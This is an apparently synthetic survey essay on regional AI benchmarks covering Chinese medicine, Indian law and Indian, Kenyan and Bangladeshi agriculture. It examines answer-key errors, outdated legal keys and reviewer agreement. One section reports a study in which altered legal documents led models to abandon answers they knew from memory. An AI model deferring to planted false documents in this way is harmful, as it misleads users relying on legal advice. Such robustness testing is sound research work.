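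Reviewers of *LingLanMedBench* (Hua, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese team's TCM benchmark of 25,620 items, had more freedom to correct the source. They had to verify the answers against reference works, including China's official pharmacopoeia, the handbook *Differential Diagnosis of TCM Symptoms* and the national teaching materials. The team barred them from consulting language models or other automated assistants, so that a model's output could not influence the answer key.

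The reviewers could also rewrite an item. If a fill-in question was vague, they specified whether it asked for a symptom or a syndrome (the pattern of symptoms on which a TCM practitioner bases treatment). They replaced options that were partly correct, listed every acceptable answer when there were several, and dropped items they could not repair. They judged an answer correct if it agreed with the standard works.

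The reported rules here also don't mention checking whether answers are up to date. The licensing questions, some of which cover health regulations, date from 2000 to 2016, before China's national law on TCM took effect in 2017. Reviewers with recent textbooks may have caught some outdated answers.

### What the TCM reviewers were checking

LingLanMedBench is more varied than an exam collection, and the reviewers' job differed from part to part. The table gives the best score among 14 models, most from 2025.

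| Part | Items | Where the items came from | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing exam | 1,832 | National exam questions | 95.5% |
| Fundamental knowledge | 5,840 | Questions that the model Qwen3-32B wrote from a database of TCM facts | 86.1% on single-choice items |
| Ready-made Chinese medicines | 5,948 | Questions that Qwen3-32B wrote from the pharmacopoeia and package inserts | 74.3% on single-choice items |
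| Finding symptoms, herbs and other terms in a text | 4,000 | Medical records and classical texts, with labels that software suggested and experts corrected | F1 of 71.7 on records and 62.1 on classical texts |
| Open clinical decisions | 2,000 | Case records of well-known physicians | F1 of 32.7 for prescriptions |
| The same decisions as multiple choice | 6,000 | Three questions on each of the 2,000 cases | 90.6% for prescriptions |

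For a prescription, F1 combines the share of the model's herbs that match the physician's with the share of the physician's herbs that the model included. The scores of 32.7 and 90.6 come from the same cases, and Hua and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the difficulty of composing a prescription without options to choose from.

For the clinical cases, experts can confirm that the answer key matches what the physician wrote, but a match does not show that every other prescription is wrong. Hua and colleagues note that the same clinical presentation can support several legitimate syndromes or treatments.

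Qwen3-32B wrote hundreds of thousands of candidate questions, and an automatic screen, which included quality scores from a language model, removed the weak ones. Licensed TCM practitioners, who were not allowed to use a language model, reviewed the rest. The 11,788 questions that passed their review make up 46 percent of the benchmark. The team does not report how many questions the practitioners reviewed, so the share they rejected is unknown.

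The evidence that Qwen3-32B had an advantage on its own questions is mixed. It tied with two DeepSeek models for the best score on single-choice questions about fundamental knowledge, but scored more than seven points below DeepSeek-R1 on those about ready-made medicines.

Reviewers can also use the scores to find where a second review would be most useful. For each of 13 tasks, Hua and colleagues made a "hard" subset of 400 items, choosing mainly those on which the 14 models had scored worst. The best overall average fell from 51.1 on the full benchmark to 31.9 on the hard subsets. Some of that fall was inevitable because the team had selected items that the same models tended to get wrong.

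Selecting items this way also tends to pick ones with wrong keys. Suppose 2 percent of the keys in a task with 2,000 items are wrong. Good models will be marked wrong on those 40 items, so the items will look very difficult. If all 40 end up in a hard subset of 400 items, 10 percent of the keys in that subset are wrong.

The results on treatment principles give this worry some support. GPT-OSS-20B scored lowest of the 14 models on the multiple-choice questions, with 68.2 percent, but highest on the hard subset, with 33.5 percent. Apart from the larger GPT-OSS-120B, every other model scored between 15 and 26 percent on the hard subset, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing among five options. The models that did better on the full set may share a misunderstanding about these cases, or they may be choosing defensible treatments that differ from the one in the record. Practitioners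 could find out by answering the 400 questions without seeing the key. Outsiders can't check the keys yet, because the team plans to release the reference answers only after the paper is accepted.

### Starting from the questions people ask

*Samiksha*, an Indian benchmark by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, was built without exam papers. The team comes from Microsoft Research India, the Collective Intelligence Project, and Karya, an organization that offers paid digital work to people in disadvantaged communities. The paper reports 23,785 questions in 11 languages, including Indian English. The questions cover health, law, education and finance, with about 540 for each combination of field and language. They don't cover farming or traditional medicine.

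To set priorities, the researchers interviewed civil-society organizations that work directly with communities. They report 14 organizations, but their breakdown by field adds up to 13. Seven already ran chatbots and could describe what people typed into them. The interviewers also asked what made an answer good or bad, and continued until new interviews produced no new themes. They then grouped their notes into eight themes for each field, plus a category for other questions.

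The themes in law are consumer complaints, family and marriage, work, accidents and theft, contracts, fraud, property and inheritance, and how the legal system works. BhashaBench's largest legal category, by contrast, is civil litigation and procedure, with 7,126 of its 24,365 law items (29 percent). A future judge needs to know civil procedure in more detail than someone whose employer has withheld their wages, who mostly needs to know whom to contact.

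Karya then paid native speakers, whom the project calls data workers, to write questions on these themes. They were trained to write specific, realistic questions that they were curious about. One person, who did not feel like taking tablets, asked in Kannada how to control diabetes without them. Another asked how to change gynecologists without awkwardness, because her current one told her mother everything.

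Language experts reviewed the questions for clarity, relevance, detail and variety. They rejected any that contained personal information, copied the training examples or sounded like a textbook or an exam. This review checks wording thoroughly, but how well the questions fit the region depends mainly on who wrote them, since a question that someone in Karnataka wants answered is by definition one that people there ask.

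Samiksha has no answer key to check for errors or outdated information. Data workers instead rated the models' answers for content, language, trustworthiness and local knowledge. In an earlier pilot on health, the team also asked them whether answers were factually correct, but they found this hard to judge. In the main study, the team asked whether they would trust the answer. People may trust a false answer or doubt a true one, so these ratings don't show whether answers are correct.

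The ratings revealed mistakes about location that a translated exam would probably miss. When asked in Bengali about paying an electricity bill online, a model recommended payment services from Bangladesh instead of Indian ones. The question was also incomplete, because Bengali is spoken in both countries and the models had not been told where the user lived. A language expert who checks whether a question sounds natural can easily miss this omission, because people in West Bengal do not normally mention that they live in India.

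### How many reviewers, and did they agree?

None of the three projects reports enough about its review of the items for an outsider to judge how reliable it was.

| | BhashaBench V1 | LingLanMedBench | Samiksha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviewed the items | BharatGen staff and consortium members | Licensed TCM practitioners for the questions that Qwen3-32B wrote, and unspecified experts for the rest | Language experts |
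| Reviewers per item | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| How they settled disagreements | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Agreement on items | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

In the BhashaBench acknowledgments, Devane et al. thank BharatGen colleagues for the manual validation and credit IIT Bombay and the management school IIM Indore, both members of the consortium, with expertise in validation. They mention domain experts but not their qualifications, so it is unclear whether a lawyer reviewed the law items or an Ayurvedic physician reviewed the Ayurveda items.

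The TCM team is easier to identify. Twelve of the paper's authors worked on data curation and validation, and nine of them are at TCM hospitals or research institutes. The acknowledgments name twelve more people who helped. It is unknown whether any two of them independently reviewed the same item.

Samiksha reports more about the ratings of answers than about the review of questions. Two people rated each of 30,510 answers, and the top three models were the same with either set of ratings. This is weak evidence that raters agreed about particular answers, though Bhat and colleagues treat it as a sign of high consistency. If one rater gives two answers 3 and 2 points and the other gives them 2 and 3, the model averages 2.5 with both raters even though they agreed on neither answer. The team does not report kappa, which would reveal such disagreement.

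Averages over thousands of answers can still rank models usefully if the raters' errors cancel out, but the differences here are small. The 14 models that people rated had average scores between about 2.43 and 2.68 on a scale from 1 to 3. Raters disagreed most on finance. One rater gave an answer about where to apply for a safe home loan high marks for trust and local relevance, and the other gave it low marks for both. The team studied such cases but does not describe a procedure for settling them.

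### Who counts as an expert?

The three projects also differ in whose judgment they rely on. The TCM benchmark uses licensed practitioners and standard textbooks. OpenAI likewise had specialists write the questions for IndQA, its benchmark on Indian culture. Samiksha gives a large role to people with no professional training, on the view that living in a community is a form of expertise.

The best argument for using professionals is that untrained people often can't tell a correct answer from a fluent mistake. Data workers in the pilot for Samiksha struggled to do this. They can even rate good advice poorly. When a user asked in Malayalam whether breastfeeding women need medicine to increase their milk, one answer named two drugs, mentioned their side effects and warned against taking them without a prescription. It scored low partly because of its medical jargon and an ending that seemed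 too technical, though a doctor might consider the warning the most important part.

Professionals can also anticipate harm that a user would not see. In the project's health workshop, experts objected to chatbots that suggest yoga or home remedies alongside advice to see a doctor about an urgent problem, because people who fear a diagnosis may choose the remedy and delay treatment. The person who asked about diabetes without tablets might be happy with an answer that these experts would consider dangerous.

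One reason to have people who live by a practice review a benchmark is that they know things professionals don't. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) argue in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, the paper on the pilot, that everyday users bring practical expectations that assessments by experts alone often lack. They cite a study in which people from outside a region were more likely to accept exaggerated or stereotyped portrayals of it as representative. A lawyer in Delhi, for example, can confirm that a legal remedy exists without knowing that the nearest office is a day's journey from the person who needs it.

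Workshop participants gave examples of such gaps. One from Nagaland, in India's northeast, said that models recommend digital and AI courses to young people there, though many of them hope to move to a bigger city and train in beauty and spa work. Finance experts said that many answers assume access to a formal bank, while most people in the communities they serve borrow informally. These participants worked for civil-society organizations or closely with poor communities, so they arguably had both kinds of expertise.

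In farming and traditional medicine, experience is itself a source of knowledge. A farmer who has sown wheat in one Himalayan valley for thirty years may have a better idea of which week to sow than an agronomist who relies on a textbook. Hua and colleagues describe TCM as resting more on accumulated clinical experience than on codified rules, yet their reviewers settled factual questions with textbooks. If that description is right, the textbooks leave out part of what a good practitioner knows.

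Experience deserves more weight when people find out that they were wrong, and this matters more than most other considerations. A farmer who sows too early sees the crop fail within months, but a healer, even a licensed one, seldom learns whether a patient who recovered would have recovered anyway. Long experience is therefore better evidence about when to sow than about whether a remedy works, though it can still establish what practitioners of a tradition do.

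People chosen from a community may not represent all of it. The pilot had fifteen data workers, aged 19 to 36. Fourteen had been to university, and all used chatbots regularly. As native speakers of Hindi, Kannada or Malayalam, they could judge whether an answer sounded natural, but it is less clear that they could speak for an elderly farmer who has never used a chatbot, or for the low-income and rural groups that the civil-society organizations serve.

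Many items do not require a choice between the two groups. A lawyer should check whether a statute is still in force, and a native speaker should check whether the question sounds like something a person would ask. The groups conflict when one considers an answer correct and the other considers it useless or harmful. Samiksha could have measured how common these conflicts are, because both groups rated models' answers to its questions, but Bhat and colleagues do not report how the experts' ratings compared with those of the data workers.

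## When is an answer about a country's law correct?

Japan lowered the age of adulthood from 20 to 18 on 1 April 2022. Before that date, a 19-year-old who bought a car without a parent's consent could usually cancel the contract. A 19-year-old who buys one now is an adult and can't cancel on that ground. In Thailand, where adulthood still begins at 20, the same buyer usually can. A reader can't determine the correct answer to an exam question about this sale without knowing the country and the date. Sometimes the answer also depends on which court decision currently stands.

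### India's new criminal codes

On 1 July 2024 the Indian government brought three new criminal laws into force and repealed the three they replaced, as its own magazine, New India Samachar (2026), confirms. NIT Hamirpur's *Awareness about new criminal laws*, a notice from a public engineering institute, lists the pairs:

| Subject | Old law | New law |
|---|---|---|
| Offences and punishments | Indian Penal Code, 1860 | Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023 |
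| Criminal procedure | Code of Criminal Procedure, 1973 | Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita, 2023 |
| Evidence | Indian Evidence Act, 1872 | Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, 2023 |

Much of India's new penal code repeats the old one under different numbers. *Correspondence Table and Comparison Summary of the Bhartatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023*, a guide by Yadav, the director of a police academy, matches the two codes section by section. The punishment for murder is unchanged, but it has moved from section 302 to section 103(1). A comparison chart from the Allahabad High Court shows the same move. Section 103 of the old code covered the right to kill in defense of property, which is now in section 41.

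Suppose an exam from 2019 asked which section sets the punishment for murder and offered 103, 299, 302 and 304. The examiners' key is 302. A model that answers 103 has stated current law, and a benchmark that copied the key marks it wrong. A model trained only on older text gets the point. Small changes to the question change the right answer:

| Question | Correct answer today |
|---|---|
| Which section punishes murder in India? | 103(1) of the new code |
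| Which section of the Indian Penal Code punished murder? | 302 |
| A murdered B in Delhi on 30 June 2024. Which section applies? | 302 of the old code |
| A murdered B in Delhi on 1 July 2024. Which section applies? | 103(1) of the new code |
| A murdered B in Dhaka on 1 July 2024. Which section applies? | 302 of Bangladesh's Penal Code |

The old code still governs the killing on 30 June because section 358 of the new code, reproduced in Devgan.in's *BNS Section 358*, repeals the old code but preserves the punishment for offences committed under it. A news agency report in Udayavani's *New criminal laws come into effect* (2024) gave a simpler rule, that police would register all new complaints under the new code while earlier cases continued under the old laws. That rule fails if someone reports the 30 June killing on 2 July, because the offence took place before the new code took effect.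 An item therefore has to state the date of the offence, not just the date of the complaint or trial.

The Dhaka answer differs because Bangladesh inherited the same code from British India and has kept it. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026), a benchmark that follows the syllabus of Bangladesh's Bar Council, includes the Penal Code of 1860 and the Evidence Act of 1872. A question in English about "the Evidence Act, 1872" therefore concerns current law in Bangladesh but mostly legal history in India.

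Many other Indian laws refer to the old codes by name. Under a notice of 16 July 2024, these references are to be read as references to the new codes (Gazette of India, 2024). A model that quotes such a law word for word may therefore name a repealed code, and a lawyer who relied on the quotation without knowing about the notice would cite the wrong code.

Some of the changes are substantive. New India Samachar counts 21 new offences and 41 sections with longer prison terms. Yadav notes that judges can now sentence people to community service, and that the minimum for culpable homicide short of murder is five years in prison. According to the guide, section 106(2), a new provision on causing death by negligence, did not take effect with the rest of the code on 1 July 2024, so a model that had memorized the new code perfectly would have been wrong about that provision on that day.

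### Answer keys that predate the change

Devane and colleagues' source list dates the bar examination papers in BhashaBench V1 to 2009–2021 and the papers for recruiting judges to 2023 or earlier, so all of them predate the new codes. Some of the law school entrance tests run to 2025, so the benchmark may contain answers from both periods without indicating which applies. The instructions for repairing scanned law papers name the Indian Penal Code, the Code of Criminal Procedure and the Evidence Act, but none of their replacements. The human reviewers compared each answer key with the original paper, which would confirm 302 as the answer.

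Old section numbers probably do less damage than one might expect. Before 2024, an examiner writing wrong answers for the murder question would have chosen nearby sections, such as 300, 304 and 307. If 103 is not an option, a model that knows both codes can still recognize 302 as the old number. The damage is greater when the current answer is among the options. An old paper might ask which of four penalties Indian criminal law does not provide for, and its correct answer, community service, would now be wrong.

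Devane and colleagues do not report how many items depend on a provision that has changed. If 3 percent of the law items did (about 730 questions) and the current answer was always among the options, a model that always gave current law would score 3 points lower than an equally knowledgeable model that gave the old law. Qwen3-235B and GPT-4o, the two best models in law, are only 0.2 points apart. This scoring error would also tend to grow, because newer models are trained on more text about the new codes.

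The team recorded the year of each paper, so it could easily fix this by beginning each question with a date, such as "Under Indian law as of May 2019". Questions about what a named old code provided need no change. But a lawyer would have to revise the answer keys before the questions could test whether a model knows current law.

Benchmark makers elsewhere need similar records. *BLAD* (Sakhawat, 2026), a collection of 1,484 Bangladeshi laws passed between 1799 and 2025, marks 1,280 as active and 203 as repealed. Someone building a test could use these labels to remove questions about repealed laws. The labels are not enough to determine what the law was on a given date in 1990, because they give only the present status and Parliament can rewrite much of a law without repealing it.

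In China, a civil code replaced the separate laws on marriage, contracts and property on 1 January 2021. A large Chinese benchmark such as LexEval, which has 14,150 questions in 23 tasks by Sakhawat's count, therefore needs a date for any question taken from an older exam paper. A few hundred outdated answer keys would hardly change the average over so many questions, so the total score can't be used to detect them.

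### Answers that depend on a court decision

The correct answer to a legal question can change even when the text of the law doesn't. Section 303 of India's old penal code made death the only punishment for a murder committed by someone already serving a life sentence. The Supreme Court struck the section down in 1983, but it stayed in the printed code until the code was repealed in 2024. During that time, a reviewer who checked a benchmark item against the code alone would have wrongly accepted "death" as the only lawful sentence.

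Some questions have no settled answer. In 2018 India's Parliament limited judges' discretion to refuse to order a party to carry out a contract. The Supreme Court held in 2022 that the change did not apply to contracts made before the amendment, but it recalled that judgment in late 2024. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) describes the amendment's application to earlier contracts as still uncertain. If a benchmark item from 2023 has an answer key saying the amendment does not apply to those contracts, the key was sound for about a year but is now doubtful.

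In early 2026 they gave 60 short cases on Indian contract law to three chatbots, ten of them on the 2018 amendment and related developments:

| System | The 50 other cases | The 10 cases on the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 46 correct | 7 correct |
| Perplexity | 40 correct | 6 correct |
| Meta AI | 36 correct | 5 correct |

John and colleagues suspect that the many older judgments in the training data outweigh the newer statute, but acknowledge that their test can't show this. The results fit that explanation, but only ten cases were about the amendment. ChatGPT scored just one case lower on them than on the previous ten, which were about damages and contract terms. The amendment cases may also have been harder for other reasons.

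One of the ten questions was about earlier contracts. Meta AI treated the matter as settled, missed the recall of the 2022 judgment and rated its own confidence at 10 out of 10. But the prompt called for "a definitive verdict", which discouraged the best answer, that the law was uncertain. Multiple-choice exams have the same weakness unless one option is that the courts have not decided.

### When one legal act changes another

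Lawyers usually have to read both a rule and the later acts that repeal, amend or prolong it to learn whether it is in force. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri et al., 2026) tests this skill using European Union law. It draws on 880 pairs of documents, dated 1953 to 2025, from the EU's official legal database, which records how acts are related. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about the effects of these relations, 161 for each of seven types.

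One question is about catches of saithe and herring on 30 December 1983. A new regulation had just replaced an earlier one on fishing quotas. The new regulation governed saithe, but herring remained under a third regulation, so a model that assumed the new regulation covered both species would choose the wrong option. The question names the acts and the date, unlike many questions in national exams.

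Seven models answered from memory, then with the two real documents, and then with altered copies that pointed toward a wrong answer without stating it. In the fishing example, the altered regulation had the word "UNIFORM" in its title and a new clause that extended it to all fishing voyages. The models were told that the documents might be incomplete or incorrect and that they could rely on their own knowledge. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and its last column shows the results for medical examination questions with altered texts.

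| Model | Law, from memory | Law, real texts | Law, altered texts | Medicine, altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 18.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 11.9 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 | 13.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 18.8 |

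Every model improved by more than 20 points when given the real texts. All but Llama fell below the 25 percent expected from guessing when given the altered texts, because the alterations favored a particular wrong option. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 62.6 to 13.4 percent, so it answered at least 49 percent of the questions correctly from memory but incorrectly after reading the altered texts.

These are the results of GPT-OSS-120B for each relation:

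| Relation | Effect on the earlier act | Real texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeals | Ends all or part of it | 88.8 | 8.7 |
| Implicitly repeals | Supersedes it without saying so | 92.5 | 9.3 |
| Renders obsolete | Removes it from the body of active law | 95.7 | 16.8 |
| Extends validity | Keeps it in force for longer | 98.8 | 7.5 |
| Extends application | Prolongs or widens the use of its rules | 91.9 | 29.8 |
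| Completes | Adds a missing provision | 91.3 | 7.5 |
| Corrects | Repairs an error, such as a wrong threshold | 88.8 | 14.3 |

With the real texts, only one of the seven models did worse on implicit repeal than on explicit repeal, so the scores don't support Molfetta and colleagues' claim that implicit repeal is a particular weakness.

They also conclude that models rely too much on documents that look authoritative, that this is worse in law than in medicine, and that larger models are more prone to it. The evidence for over-reliance is strong, but the evidence for a contrast with medicine is weaker, because four of the seven models scored lower with altered medical texts than with altered legal ones. The effect of size is also uncertain. Llama-3.1-8B was misled least by the altered texts, but it also gained the least from the real ones, so it may have made less use of the documents.

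The questions need more checking, because the audit of 100 items used three language models instead of lawyers. Gemini 2.5 Flash seems to have answered only about half of the items when given the documents. Its reported score of 95.3 percent for one relation is impossible with 161 questions, since 153 correct answers would give 95.0 percent and 154 would give 95.7. All its scores by relation are possible with groups of 85 or 86 questions.

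It was somewhat reasonable for the models to defer to the documents, because they could not check them against the official versions. A skillfully altered regulation might mislead a lawyer too. In practice, an AI legal assistant may answer from whatever documents its search finds. If a law firm's database still held only the old Indian penal code, the assistant would probably cite section 302 for a murder committed last week.

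### What multiple-choice law leaves out

Language models do very well on many multiple-choice law exams. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 6,218 questions from Indian law-school entrance tests and exams for recruiting judges in Delhi. It scored their answers with the official keys on the examiners' scale, deducting a quarter of a mark for each wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 182.5 out of 200 on the preliminary exam for Delhi's junior judges, compared with 162.7 for the top human scorers. It also beat the top scorers' average on the three other exams.

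No independent results for more recent models on the All India Bar Examination appear to have been published. Webindia123's *LeXi AI, an Indian legal AI, topped AIBE* (2026) is a press release from a company that ranked its own product first. Its figures need an outside check, which should be easy because the exam paper and answer key are public.

A high multiple-choice score can partly reflect clues in the options. Molfetta and colleagues showed models only the answer options from three English-language law tests in MMLU, without the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash still chose the right option 65.4 percent of the time on average, and 84.3 percent of the time in international law. Either the wording of the options gives away many answers or the model has memorized the items. This experiment would be easy to repeat on the Indian exams.

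Even a perfect test question usually gives the model information that a lawyer would have to find. In one case that John and colleagues wrote, a seller breaks an agreement and the buyer hires someone else without first giving written notice. The question is whether the buyer can recover the cost of this "substituted performance" under the amended Specific Relief Act. This wording supplies the statute, the remedy and the crucial fact. A real client might say only that the seller let them down and that they want their money back. The lawyer would have to know that the Act requires at least 30 days' written notice, and ask whether the client gave it. Perplexity still failed, because it gave a made-up notice period of seven days.

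*PROSLEX* comes closer to testing whether a model can find the relevant law. For this dataset, Adhikary, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had legal experts read the facts of 1,623 Indian criminal cases and mark the passages that supported each charge. The experts used section numbers from the old penal code, which is correct because the judgments date from 1950 to 2016. But they used only seven of its sections, and the prompt lists the possible charges with descriptions, while a prosecutor has to choose from the whole code.

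An example from *PROSLEX* shows how hard it is to apply a legal definition to facts. Three men attacked a farmer who had stopped them from crossing his land, and the farmer died. The experts labelled the case as murder and rioting. Under the old code, rioting required a group of at least five people, but the printed facts mention only three. Either the full judgment mentions others or the rioting label is wrong. A multiple-choice exam can test this reasoning only if the examiner includes the number of attackers and offers a charge that depends on it.

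Procedure in a particular court is harder to test with multiple-choice questions. They can test whether a model knows how many days a party has to appeal, but not whether a court would accept an appeal the model writes. Juvekar and colleagues also used papers from the exam that lawyers must pass to file cases in India's Supreme Court. In a trial of the drafting paper, the examiner could not mark Gemini 2.5 Pro's work because it did not follow the Court's required format. On the other written papers, which covered procedure, ethics and leading cases, none of the three models tested matched the top human candidate's total score. Graders complained that the models left out controlling precedents and cited well-known cases without explaining why they mattered.

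## Do agricultural questions test local farming or textbook agronomy?

The right advice for a farmer often depends on more than the country and the date. On the irrigated plains of Punjab, the usual advice is to sow wheat in the first half of November. On unirrigated land in central India, farmers sow in the second half of October, because the seed has to germinate in moisture left over from the monsoon. A Punjab farmer whose field is under cotton until the end of November can't sow before December, and then needs a variety that ripens quickly, because spring heat shrivels grain that ripens late.

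An exam might ask for the best time to sow wheat in India and offer mid-September, late October, early November and mid-December. The answer key gives early November, which is right for irrigated land in the north. A model that has learned this answer is marked correct but may give a farmer in central India the wrong date. To make the question valid, the examiner would have to name the district, say whether the land is irrigated and state what grew there before. Other questions depend on the soil, the variety, this week's market price or what the nearest shop has in stock.

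The right answers to some farming questions change within days, so a fixed answer key cannot capture them. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, who asks in Swahili when to plant because the rains are late. The advisory system in the example fetches a weather forecast and combines it with planting calendars for beans. The paper comes from the AIEP Initiative, a program funded by the Gates Foundation in which five teams built AI advisory services for small farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar.

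The same program asked agronomists to help write multiple-choice questions. They found it difficult to write nontrivial questions with one correct answer regardless of context. The right advice could depend on the previous crop, the fertilizer already on the field, and which inputs the farmer could find and afford, sometimes with help from a government scheme. Anyone who writes an agricultural exam faces the same problem, which is easiest to avoid by asking about things that are the same on every farm.

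### What the examinations cover

The agriculture part of BhashaBench V1 has 25 subdomains. Agronomy, the study of growing field crops, accounts for 33 percent of the items. Agronomy, horticulture and soil science together account for 55 percent. Only 48 items cover veterinary science and 34 cover fisheries, while 661 cover general knowledge and reasoning.

Devane and colleagues report these scores for Qwen3-235B, the benchmark's top model:

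| Subdomain | Items | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agricultural biotechnology | 524 | 91.6 |
| Agricultural microbiology | 111 | 91.0 |
| Plant sciences and physiology | 129 | 86.8 |
| Entomology | 696 | 77.4 |
| Soil science | 1,357 | 72.4 |
| Agronomy | 5,078 | 71.9 |
| Seed science and technology | 202 | 66.3 |
| Natural resource management | 193 | 65.8 |
| Horticulture | 2,070 | 65.0 |
| Nematology | 184 | 63.0 |

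The three highest-scoring subjects are laboratory sciences. Their facts, such as which enzyme cuts DNA at a given sequence, are the same everywhere, and models are trained on a great deal of English text about them. Horticulture includes local matters such as which mango suits which region, so its lower score is consistent with models being weaker on local practice. But nematology, the study of roundworms, is about as universal as microbiology and has the lowest score of all 25 subjects. The scores may depend more on how much text is available on each subject than on how local the subject is, and the exam papers may also differ in difficulty.

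Devane and colleagues single out seed science as a weak area, but Qwen3-235B scores lower in three other subdomains. The description fits the base version of Gemma-2-27B better, since seed science is its worst subdomain at 47.5 percent, compared with 77.7 for biotechnology. Seed science has only 202 items, so Qwen's score there has a margin of error of about 6.5 points either way, and the model may not be worse at seed science than at agronomy. Qwen's 25-point gap between biotechnology and seed science is far too large to be chance. Its 7-point gap between agronomy and horticulture is also too large to be chance, because both subdomains have thousands of items.

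None of the 25 subdomains covers weather. About 64.4 percent of the logged farmers' queries behind *Agribot* (2025), a question-answering system, concerned the weather. An exam paper can't include questions about tomorrow's forecast, so a benchmark made of exam papers leaves out the topic these farmers asked about most. *Agribot* answers weather queries by calling a weather service, which tests software more than knowledge. Answers to the other queries often differed by state and district.

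*AgriEval* (2025) is a comparable collection from China, with 14,697 multiple-choice and 2,167 open questions from college-level and professional exams, in 29 subcategories. Its stated aim is to correct two faults of earlier tests, which had very few questions on agriculture and hardly any at expert level. But adding expert questions doesn't necessarily test the local knowledge that matters to a farmer, since a question on the biochemistry of photosynthesis can be at expert level without being about any particular place.

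Language models could already pass agricultural exams by 2023, when *GPT-4 as an Agronomist Assistant?* tested them on exams and question sets from Brazil, India and the United States. On exams that agronomists take to earn credits for renewing their certification, GPT-4 answered 93 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 88 percent for GPT-3.5. It also outscored students on the one set with published student scores. Scores were already so close to the maximum that exams of this kind can't be used to distinguish today's models.

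### Questions written from papers and manuals

Several teams have written new questions instead of collecting old ones. *SeedBench* (Ying, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers plant breeding, from finding genes to choosing where to plant a variety. Experts picked 279 passages from 113 documents, and GPT-4 turned them into questions and answers. Experts then removed about 20 percent of the questions because they were irrelevant or lacked context, which left 2,264. They rejected the poorly worded question "Is rice planted in Beijing or Shanghai?", but the benchmark still has a category on which areas suit a given variety.

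By the paper's count, models have to answer only 849 of SeedBench's questions from their own knowledge. The rest come with a passage to summarize, classify or search for the answer. SeedBench scores single-choice questions by accuracy and written answers by how much of their wording matches the reference. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest average among 26 models, 63.3, followed by GPT-4 with 62.1. GPT-4 may have had an advantage on questions it wrote.

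Two models that write out their reasoning, QwQ-32B and a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored only about 34. The scoring method is a simpler explanation for this than the one Ying and colleagues suggest, that reasoning skill does not carry over to plant breeding. The method measures matching words, so it penalizes every word that is not in the reference, and a reply that spells out its reasoning contains many such words.

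Ying and colleagues also mention AgXQA, an earlier benchmark for agricultural extension, the public services that advise farmers. Two other benchmarks have similar names. *AgriBench* (2024) compared five models that read images as well as text, and its makers call it a work in progress. AgriBench-13K, part of *AgriGPT* (2025), has 12,780 text items in 13 types of task. Experts defined the tasks, and software expanded their seed questions into thousands more. This adds items with little effort, but it can't add knowledge of a district that the seed questions lacked.

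A Bangladeshi project, *KrishokChat* (Reza, Nimi and Shahid, 2026), has a stronger link to one country's farms. Its 85,979 Bengali items were built from 284 official publications by 13 institutions. Software varied the wording of the questions, including across six dialects. The answers to the factual questions come straight from the publications and cite their source, so a reviewer can check them against the original.

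The most demanding part concerns pests, diseases and fertilizer. A reply that recommends a chemical counts as correct only if the chemical, dose and unit all match the source. The best of the six models tested from memory, a Gemini 2.5 model, got 43.6 percent right. Its score rose to 51.7 percent when it was given the relevant passage, and a Gemma 4 model reached 54.1 percent. Even with the passage, every model gave unsupported information about chemicals in 4 to 7 percent of cases.

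KrishokChat also has 16,896 items in which the farmer leaves out an important detail, such as the crop. The correct response is to ask for the most helpful missing detail from six possibilities. Exams almost never give credit for this, but a good adviser would do it if a farmer asked only when to sow wheat. Reza and colleagues treat their results on this part as exploratory. They found that fine-tuning a model on the benchmark's answers made it less likely to refuse unsafe requests.

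### Questions that farmers asked

Reza and colleagues collected 1,000 real questions to test whether results on the main benchmark would carry over to them. Three hundred came from interviews in the districts of Rajshahi and Natore, where the team asked farmers what they would have asked an extension officer. The rest came from Facebook groups and a question-and-answer site. The team tested models on 350 of the questions and scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how many words it shared with the reference answer. The table compares these scores with those on general questions the team built from the manuals. All the models answered from memory.

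| Model | Questions from manuals | Farmers' questions |
|---|---|---|
| KrishokChat-4B (fine-tuned on the benchmark) | 0.314 | 0.117 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.165 | 0.008 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.136 | 0.084 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.113 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.104 | 0.220 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.087 | 0.138 |

The models' ranking changed almost completely on the farmers' questions. KrishokChat-4B, which the team had trained on questions from the same manuals as the first set, was far ahead on that set but scored about half as much as Gemini on the farmers' questions. Gemini and Gemma did better on the farmers' questions than on the first set, so those questions were not simply harder. The most likely explanation is that training taught KrishokChat-4B to write like a government manual, which helps when the question also comes from one.

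The scores mean little because the reference answers are raw passages. Reza and colleagues acknowledge that a short, fully correct reply can therefore score badly. GPT-OSS-120B scored almost zero, probably because of some fault in its replies rather than a lack of knowledge, since it got a third of the treatment questions right from memory.

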